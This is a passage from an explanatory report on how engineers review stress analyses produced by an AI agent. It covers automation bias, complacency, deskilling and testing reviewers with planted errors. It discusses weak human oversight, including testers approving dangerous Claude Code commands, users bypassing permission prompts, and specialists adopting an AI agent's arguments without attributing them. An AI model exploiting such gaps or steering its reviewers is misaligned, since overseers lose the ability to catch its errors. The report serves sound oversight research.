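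The reviewer could also overlook the letter herself. She would then predict 267 megapascals, see 267 in the report and feel reassured, though both numbers would be wrong. She would catch the error only at step 2, and only if the package includes the letter. At GKN, the engine manufacturer also communicated the 1.04 factor separately from the raw load data, so an engineer who opened just the data file wouldn't have seen it.

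Some parts, such as a casting with curved walls, are too complicated for a hand formula. For these, the reviewer might predict a range for the stress, or check that the total force at the supports balances the loads in the customer's documents. The force balance would expose a wrong unit or a missing factor. But it wouldn't show whether the mesh is fine enough to capture the peak stress in a sharp corner, so she would still need to check the mesh at step 3.

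A reviewer who finds a mistake may want to correct it herself, which is often quicker than sending the analysis back. But she would then have written part of the analysis, and someone else would have to verify it. A stress office therefore does well to separate finding errors from fixing them. One group did this when participants in the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues designed their own review screens.

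The reason a reviewer records is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

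Those decisions had no single right answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an auditor who reads a well-argued approval can't tell whether the argument came from the engineer or from the agent's report. A stress value the engineer entered before seeing the agent's answer is much better evidence that she thought about the part herself.

### What it costs to judge first

Step 1 is the step reviewers will most want to skip. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can continue. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a working example for evaluating documents. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, and the software then shows the two side by side, with excerpts from the source document as evidence.

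*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives a good reason to hide the AI's answer from the reviewer at first. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, people answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was available, participants almost stopped declining, even if it appeared on the screen without their asking. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but participants with AI advice still declined far less often than those without it.

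Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments show how people behave in the worst case but not how often it occurs. The worst case matters here because six wrong results reach the invented firm's reviewers each week. "I don't know" is also a valuable answer in a stress office, because the result then goes to someone who may know.

Making people commit first doesn't always work. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce bias in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't much like effortful thinking. An engineer can also enter a guess at step 1 just to get to the agent's answer. Requiring the calculation as well as the number would make that harder.

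People also tend to dislike these designs. Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome. If the chief engineer treats step 1 as optional when the office is busy, reviewers will probably skip it when they are most likely to miss something.

The effect on review time is less clear. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiology readers who saw the AI's findings from the start with readers who first made a provisional decision. Those who decided first took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. A radiology reader has to look at the image either way, whereas a stress engineer can review a report without doing a hand calculation. Step 1 may well add time for her.

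If step 1 added ten minutes to each of the hypothetical chief engineer's 20 weekly reviews, the reviews would fill 92% of the available review time, up from 75%. According to the queueing formula, the average wait would grow from 2.25 review hours to about 10.

An engineer who has committed to a number may also defend it when it is wrong and reject a correct result. She should therefore recheck her own arithmetic before rejecting a result for not matching her number.

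If the agent normally submits a part only when its calculated margin is positive, the reviewer can guess from the request itself that the agent's answer is a pass, even when the stress value is hidden.

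## Why qualified reviewers approve wrong work

An engineer with the load table, enough time and the authority to reject a result can still approve the wrong flap bracket. Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades, often in pilots and other people who monitor automated equipment.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. It concludes that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong advice.

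Automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent bias, which also occurs in teams. A chief engineer with thirty years' experience should therefore expect to be susceptible to both.

Reviewers also miss errors because they are tired or rushed, because they have lost the skill to find them, or because faults are rare. A firm can look for signs of each problem if its release system records what reviewers open, enter and decide, but every sign could have an innocent explanation.

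| Problem | What it looks like in review records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Less checking after a run of correct results | The longer since a reviewer's last rejection, the less often they open the load table | Recent parts were simpler |
| Too much weight on the AI's answer | Reviewers whose own estimate differs from the agent's nearly always decide that theirs was wrong | The agent was right |
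| Missing rare faults | Approval notes mention a discrepancy and explain it away | Most discrepancies are harmless |
| Fatigue | Rejections become rarer late in the day | The system puts the most serious parts first |
| Time pressure | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | A batch of similar parts was quick to check |
| Loss of skill | Hand estimates are blank or very wide, and more results go up to the chief engineer | The parts have become harder |

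### An experiment with 1,053 testers

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared user approval with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

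Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

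| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The second figure is rough because it rests on six cases, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

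Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline could be due to complacency after a long run of harmless requests or to fatigue, and the experiment can't separate the two. The decline doesn't explain most of the failures, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

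Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also reported that real users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the 3% figure suggests that many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are probably safe. In the invented firm, where 6 of the 100 escalated results are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 94. A user can also reject a plan without finding an error, because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% is large enough to suggest that people think harder about a few big decisions than about many small ones.

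Many users also avoided the small decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In a stress office, the same frustration might create pressure to shorten the list of parts that trigger a hold.

### How far this applies to a chief engineer

The chief engineer in the invented firm reviews 20 results a week and can spend 45 minutes on each. This is closer to reviewing plans than to approving commands. The chief knows the product and can remember how earlier brackets failed. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong.

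In other ways, the chief's task is harder. The dangerous command was visible in the request itself, but a chief who reads only the agent's report can't see that the side load is reversed. The chief also has project managers waiting for an answer.

Personal liability gives the chief engineer a strong reason to check, but it can also make agreement feel safer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, says that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. A chief engineer who holds up a delivery over a result that later proves correct will have to justify the delay, while the consequences of wrongly approving a bracket may not appear for years.

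The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the detection rate in a 45-minute review with a hand calculation. It is more plausible for a chief engineer who clears twenty reports in an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review an AI's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on practising engineers who review AI-generated calculations. The GKN Aerospace researchers noticed over-reliance in themselves, but that is only anecdotal evidence. The best evidence about experts comes from doctors who read medical images with AI assistance.

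### Less checking after a run of correct results

If 6% of escalated results are wrong, a reviewer who handles 20 a week will see no wrong results in about three weeks out of ten. After several such weeks, the reviewer has real evidence that the agent is good at this work. The reviewer naturally spends less time on the next bracket and more on a casting that looks difficult, and usually nothing goes wrong.

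*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on these risks in medicine, warns that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and they are at the end of a shift. It also reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In a stress office, the equivalent of "normal" is a positive margin of safety, which nearly every report contains.

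The best-supported way to prevent complacency is to have people do the task themselves from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this method as empirically well understood, and its computer model of human performance reproduces the effect. A stress office could regularly give a reviewer a part to analyse without the agent. The original findings concern people monitoring automated systems. The method is likely to help people who review finished calculations too, but this is unproven.

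Reminding reviewers to stay alert is easier, but Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions about practice, training and instructions give little reason to expect it to work.

### Too much weight on the AI's answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The researchers showed them suggested ratings from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

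| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology news site, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading. Correct suggestions may have caused some of the gap by raising the scores in the first column. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

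A later experiment did test readers without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers examine mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The median share of those 14 cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

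False alarms did much less harm. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the readers were right more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). They could look at a marked area and dismiss it, but nothing prompted them to look again at an unmarked one.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the cancers the tool had missed, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47. That difference looks too small to explain the whole fall in detection. The readers may also have looked at some of these cancers and judged them harmless because the tool hadn't marked them. The study had only 10 readers and a test set full of AI errors, so its numbers won't match ordinary practice.

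The unmarked cancers are the closest parallel to the flap bracket. Suppose the release system flags the agent's coarse mesh around the bolt holes. The stress engineer studies the mesh, finds it acceptable and approves the bracket. She never checks the direction of the side load because the system didn't flag it. The flag on the mesh is useful, but it may make her less likely to find the error in the load. Reviewers should therefore have a short list of items, including the loads, that they check regardless of what the system flags.

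Experts don't always defer to AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial didn't test this. In a stress office, the same habit would lead engineers to reject correct work. Deference isn't specific to AI, either. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A chief engineer could likewise put too much weight on a trusted discipline lead's approval.

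The most direct countermeasure is to have the reviewer record an estimate before seeing the agent's answer, though experiments on this have had mixed results. The evidence for training is discouraging. Sánchez describes another trial, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some then received AI suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no added errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it.

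According to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography experiment, Dratsch has suggested other remedies, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities could backfire in a stress office, because language models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

### Missing rare faults

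A reviewer can check every result and still miss rare faults. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, explains that people get worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. The paper distinguishes this loss of vigilance from complacency about a reliable system.

When errors are rare, it is also more reasonable for a reviewer to dismiss a possible sign of one. Suppose a hand calculation differs from the agent's stress by 8% in half of the wrong results and a tenth of the correct ones (these figures are also invented). If 6 results in 100 are wrong, about one in four of these differences comes from an error. If the agent improves until only 1 result in 100 is wrong, about one in twenty-one does. The reviewer correctly learns from experience that an 8% difference is nearly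 always harmless, but will then approve the rare bracket where the difference comes from a real error.

A better agent can therefore help less than it seems to. If the number of wrong results reaching reviewers fell from six a week to three, but reviewers caught 33% of them instead of 67%, they would still approve two wrong results a week.

The mammography experiments are weak evidence about the effect of rare errors because so many of their AI suggestions were wrong, 12 of 40 in one and 28 of 60 in the other. Anthropic's experiment is closer to that situation, with one dangerous command in a session of mostly routine ones, but it didn't vary how often such commands appeared. So there is no good figure for how much rarity alone would lower an engineer's detection rate.

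The six-step review should help reviewers catch rare faults, because they have to explain any difference that could turn a pass into a fail, even after seeing many harmless ones. Nobody appears to have tested this on engineers. The firm can also plant errors in the work sent for review, so that reviewers encounter faults more often.

### Fatigue and time pressure

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. A stress engineer's work is more varied than watching a display, which probably helps, but by the fifth load table of the day she may be reading the numbers without comparing them. Reviewing in short sessions, early in the day and with breaks between them, is an obvious countermeasure that takes little effort, though its benefit for checking calculations is uncertain.

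A firm can measure how time of day affects its own reviewers by randomly assigning some routine results to morning or afternoon review. Without random assignment, rejections might fall after lunch only because the difficult work was reviewed in the morning.

Time pressure can affect a reviewer who isn't tired. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks suggests that 45 minutes of review between two phone calls is less effective than 45 uninterrupted minutes. A firm should therefore protect review time in the calendar as well as limit the queue. Warnings also take time to read. In the mammography experiment with eye tracking, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. If the firm adds automated flags to its reports but doesn't change the schedule, reviewers will have less time for everything else.

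More review time won't prevent every wrong approval. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biased thinking does, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. An engineer who doesn't know how composite panels fail could spend three hours reviewing a wrong analysis and still approve it.

### Loss of skill

*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising the work that the system now does for them. An engineer who reviews stress analyses for five years without building a model may become slower to recognise a bad one.

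The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

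The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so the AI had not clearly improved on the doctors' original performance.

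The cause of the fall is disputed, and the study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of a national screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients, and accept that it may have affected the results. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and some of that could be chance variation evening out.

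Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, which becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. Replying to this and other letters, three of the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

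Two later studies found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

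The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a problem, because the statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, the doctors did the unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed.

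*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline over three years of AI use at one centre, and that doctors who were already good at it improved. But the study team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

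Together, these studies fit a short-term change in attention better than a permanent loss of skill. This is somewhat reassuring for a stress office, but endoscopists who use AI still perform the whole examination themselves. A stress engineer whose firm gives every analysis to an agent may stop doing analyses, a much larger loss of practice than any of these doctors experienced. A junior engineer could become a reviewer without having done enough analyses to learn what a wrong one looks like.

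Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", which means scheduled periods of routine or simulated work without the AI system. They also recommend auditing performance separately with and without the system. The World Economic Forum article makes a similar proposal and compares it with pilots' regular practice without autopilot. Neither presents a trial showing that such practice preserves reviewers' skill.

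The invented firm could have each of its five reviewers complete one four-hour analysis a month without the agent. This would take 20 hours a month, enough time for about 27 reviews. It would also occasionally return control to the reviewers, which seems to reduce complacency, and help them show that they can reproduce the agent's results, as North Carolina requires. The analyses should include unfamiliar parts, since an engineer who repeats the same simple bracket every month will mainly maintain the skills needed for that bracket.

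## Measuring whether the review works

The approval rate is the easiest number for the invented firm to collect about its reviewers, but one of the least useful. A perfect reviewer would approve 94 of the week's 100 escalated results, but so would a reviewer who rejected six at random. The random reviewer would catch only 6% of the errors on average, and none in about two weeks out of three.

### What the existing records can show

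If the firm checks which rejections were justified, it knows how many errors its reviewers found, but not how many they missed. If justified rejections fall from four a week to two, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have become careless.

Review time is useful mainly for identifying approvals that were too fast to involve a proper check. Nobody can compare a 40-row load table with a finite element model in 90 seconds, so an engineer who approves one that quickly almost certainly hasn't checked it properly. Among slower reviews, time is a poor guide to quality. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for mistakes in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their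 accuracy. A manager who looked only at review times could have wrongly concluded that the reviews had become better or worse.

A comment is good evidence of a check only if it contains something that isn't in the agent's report, such as a hand calculation.

Records of what a reviewer clicked and opened can also mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent while researchers tracked their eyes, heart activity and every action on screen. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained an error that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes contained a silent error that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent errors while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the error, and others found evidence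 of it but misread it. Similarly, a stress engineer could open every file in the package and zoom in on the stress plot without checking the direction of the side load.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments on oversight are controlled studies of artificial checking tasks with proxy measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real workplaces. A stress office therefore has no published detection rate it can use and has to measure its own.

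### Planting known errors

The direct way to find out what reviewers miss is to give them results that the firm already knows are wrong. A planted error is a known fault put into the review stream on purpose. The invented firm could do it like this:

1. Choose the faults. Take them from past rejections, from defects that turned up later and from known weaknesses of the agent, and sort them by type and severity. Most should turn a pass into a fail.
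2. Start from a verified result, change one thing and run the whole analysis again. For the flap bracket, this means reversing the side load in a correct model, so that the stress plot, the tool log and the report all agree on 180 megapascals.
3. Enter the job in a secret register, with the fault, the correct answer and the intended reviewer. Two people who do no reviewing keep the register.
4. Send the job through the normal queue at a low rate, to an engineer who hasn't seen the original.
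5. Block its release permanently. The block has to hold even if every reviewer approves the job.
6. Tell the reviewer about the fault once she has decided, and score the outcome by type of fault.

Step 2 is needed because a new stress typed straight into a finished report would not match the plot, and a reviewer could reject the job without looking at the loads.

Step 5 matters most because if a planted error escaped, the firm would have made a dangerous part on purpose. The block should work even if nobody remembers to remove the job. Giving the job a part number that the purchasing system doesn't recognise adds a second barrier. Each week, someone other than the person who planted the errors should compare the register with the list of released results. Planted jobs also have to stay out of the reference set for the novelty trigger and out of any files the agent can learn from.

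A rejection counts as a find only if the reviewer identified the planted fault. An engineer who sends the bracket back because she dislikes the mesh has missed the reversed load, even though she rejected the bracket. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a similar procedure for judging AI output in science, requires the person to locate the change by quoting the evidence and recomputing the quantity.

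Experienced reviewers should take the test too. Since May 2000, the American nuclear industry has required inspectors who look for cracks with ultrasound to pass a test that simulates field examinations, with flaws hidden in some of the mock-ups. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, reports that the first-attempt pass rate among experienced, certified inspectors is rarely above 50%.

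### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has the most experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, an X-ray system occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener who reads the images presses a button when something looks suspicious and immediately learns whether the system planted it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system planted threats in 2.9% of bags. The invented firm would match that rate if it added three planted errors a week to its 100 escalated results.

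The researchers wanted to know how many planted images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from ability rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but the researchers strongly recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener. In the periods when the images were hard enough, it took about 100 images per screener to reach 0.7. Over the whole four years, it took 214 on average to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

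At three a week, the invented firm would need more than three years to give each of its five reviewers 100 planted errors. The number needed may be different for engineers, but it is unlikely to be small. The firm should therefore use planted errors to measure the group and the review process, and shouldn't rank individual engineers on a handful of results.

Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But they found a smaller share of the real items than of the planted images, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. A stress office's own score will probably also overstate the share of real errors it catches.

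One reason could be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. In 34% of the images, the screeners saw either a technical flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a scenario no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

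The flaws mattered less than these percentages suggest. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners. Threats lying at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The paper estimates that without the odd angles, the share of planted threats that screeners missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

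Planted jobs may be easier to spot in a stress office, because documents can contain more obvious giveaways. If every planted job has a file date from last year, engineers will learn to look at the date. The firm can test for this by mixing real and planted jobs and asking an engineer to pick out the planted ones without checking the analysis. If she does much better than chance, the planted jobs need to look more like real ones.

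Reviewers can also become familiar with the planted faults. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because most screeners were near the top of the scale. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned the stored pictures, and the data couldn't separate the two. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. The firm should retire a planted fault once a few reviewers have seen it, since engineers talk to each other.

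Reviewers may also resent being tested, with some reason. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and a screener can protect their pay by flagging nearly every bag, which raises the score but lengthens the queue. An engineer can likewise raise their score by rejecting anything slightly odd. The firm should test the chief engineer along with the other reviewers, and tell them all that it plants errors, roughly how many, and that it uses the scores to fix the process.

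People who know they are being tested may work differently, so it matters that reviewers can't tell which jobs are planted. Forensic laboratories have faced the same problem. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* explains that a declared test can't show how the whole system performs, because the analysts know about it. Between September 2015 and July 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center submitted 317 blood samples disguised as real cases, and 89 of them contained no alcohol. Alcohol-free samples are as necessary as positive ones because they show whether a laboratory reports alcohol that isn't there.

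Planted images have also shown when detection declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer planted items after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. Airports can detect such a small change because they plant so many images. The invented firm plants three items a week, so it would not notice.

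### What 40 planted errors can show

Suppose the firm plants 40 errors in a quarter, about three a week, and its reviewers find 28. The estimated detection rate is 28 / 40, or 70%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 83%. If the true rate were at the lower end, reviewers would find 28 or more of the errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, they would find 28 or fewer equally rarely.

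So the firm's reviewers probably find more than half of errors like these, and they almost certainly miss some. The firm can't tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%. If the reviewers find only 24 of 40 in the next quarter, the drop could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors. If the reviewers find 112 of 160, the estimate is still 70%, and the interval is about 62% to 77%.

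In the earlier example, the engineers found four of six wrong results in a week. The 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is 22% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the firm planted ten errors of each of four types:

| Planted fault | Found | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in the wrong direction | 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
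| Wrong unit | 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Unrealistic support | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Missing load factor | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| All | 28 of 40 | 70% | 53% to 83% |

Ten of each is too few for precise estimates, but the missing load factor should be investigated. The reviewers may not be getting the letters that modify the load table.

The 70% also depends on the mix of planted faults. If the firm had planted 30 wrong units and 10 missing factors, the same reviewers would have found about 75%. If it had planted 10 wrong units and 30 missing factors, they would have found about 45%. The firm can therefore raise its score just by planting faults that are easier to find. It should either keep the mix constant or weight the detection rate for each type of fault by how often the agent makes that mistake.

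NASA had a similar problem when measuring how well its inspectors found cracks. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) re-examines a 1973 study that the agency had used for decades to decide how small a crack its inspectors could reliably find. The study had too few cracks of any one size, so its analyst grouped different sizes together, in one case from 0.017 to 0.178 inches deep. The calculation assumed that every crack in a group was equally easy to detect, but the larger ones were easier, so including them overstated how well inspectors found the small ones. Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data with modern methods and found that the sizes NASA had treated as reliably detectable were generally too small.

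### Runs without a miss

If reviewers find every planted error, the estimated detection rate is 100%, which is not credible. The lowest detection rate that is reasonably consistent with the results is more useful.

Suppose the true detection rate is d and each find is independent of the others. The chance of finding k errors in a row is d multiplied by itself k times, or dᵏ. For a bound with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for d:

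dᵏ = 0.05, so d = 0.05^(1/k)

With a detection rate below this value, a run of k finds would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Planted errors found in a row | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The same formula applies to an agent's successes, so the ten correct runs in Pradas-Gómez and colleagues' trial at GKN Aerospace support a success rate of only about 74%.

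When inspectors at NASA have to prove that they can find cracks of a certain size in critical metal parts, one accepted test is to examine specimens containing 29 such cracks, along with some uncracked specimens, and find all 29. According to Parker and colleagues, passing demonstrates a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

The test is hard to pass. An inspector whose true rate is 90% has a 5% chance of passing, one at 95% has a 23% chance, and even one at 99% has only a 75% chance. An inspector who misses once may therefore still be above 90%, but the firm needs more tests before it can say so.

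If the invented firm plants ten errors of each type a quarter, its reviewers would need to go about nine months without missing a reversed load to support a 90% detection rate for that error, and more than seven years to support 99%. The bound applies only to faults like the planted ones, under similar working conditions. If the firm redesigns the review package or replaces half of its reviewers, it should start a new count.

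### Better reviewers or stricter ones

A detection rate means little without the false rejection rate. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) points out that an inspector who calls everything flawed will find every flaw. This is why NASA's tests include specimens with no flaw. The guidebook recommends agreeing before the test on the highest acceptable rate of false calls, and uses 1% in its examples.

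The hypothetical firm can measure false rejections on its ordinary work, since most of the results its engineers see are correct. When a reviewer rejects a result, a second engineer checks whether the agent was right. The second engineer may be inclined to side with a colleague, so the firm can also plant some results already verified as correct and see whether they are rejected.

Suppose the reviewers detect 70% of errors and reject 5% of correct results in one quarter, then 80% and 10% in the next. They may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be rejecting more of everything.

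Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, can separate the two. Gaube and colleagues recommend using it to think about monitoring AI systems. The theory assumes that each result makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong results tend to cause more suspicion than correct ones, but some correct results cause more than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any result that raises suspicion above a personal threshold. A reviewer who lowers the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct work.

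If both kinds of suspicion follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the two peaks shows how well the reviewer can tell wrong from right. This distance is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below.

| | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
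|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 70% | 5% | 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17 |
| Second quarter | 80% | 10% | 0.842 + 1.282 = 2.12 |

The two values are practically the same. The reviewers have become stricter but no better at telling correct results from incorrect ones. If they had detected 80% of errors while still rejecting 5% of correct results, d′ would have risen to 2.49.

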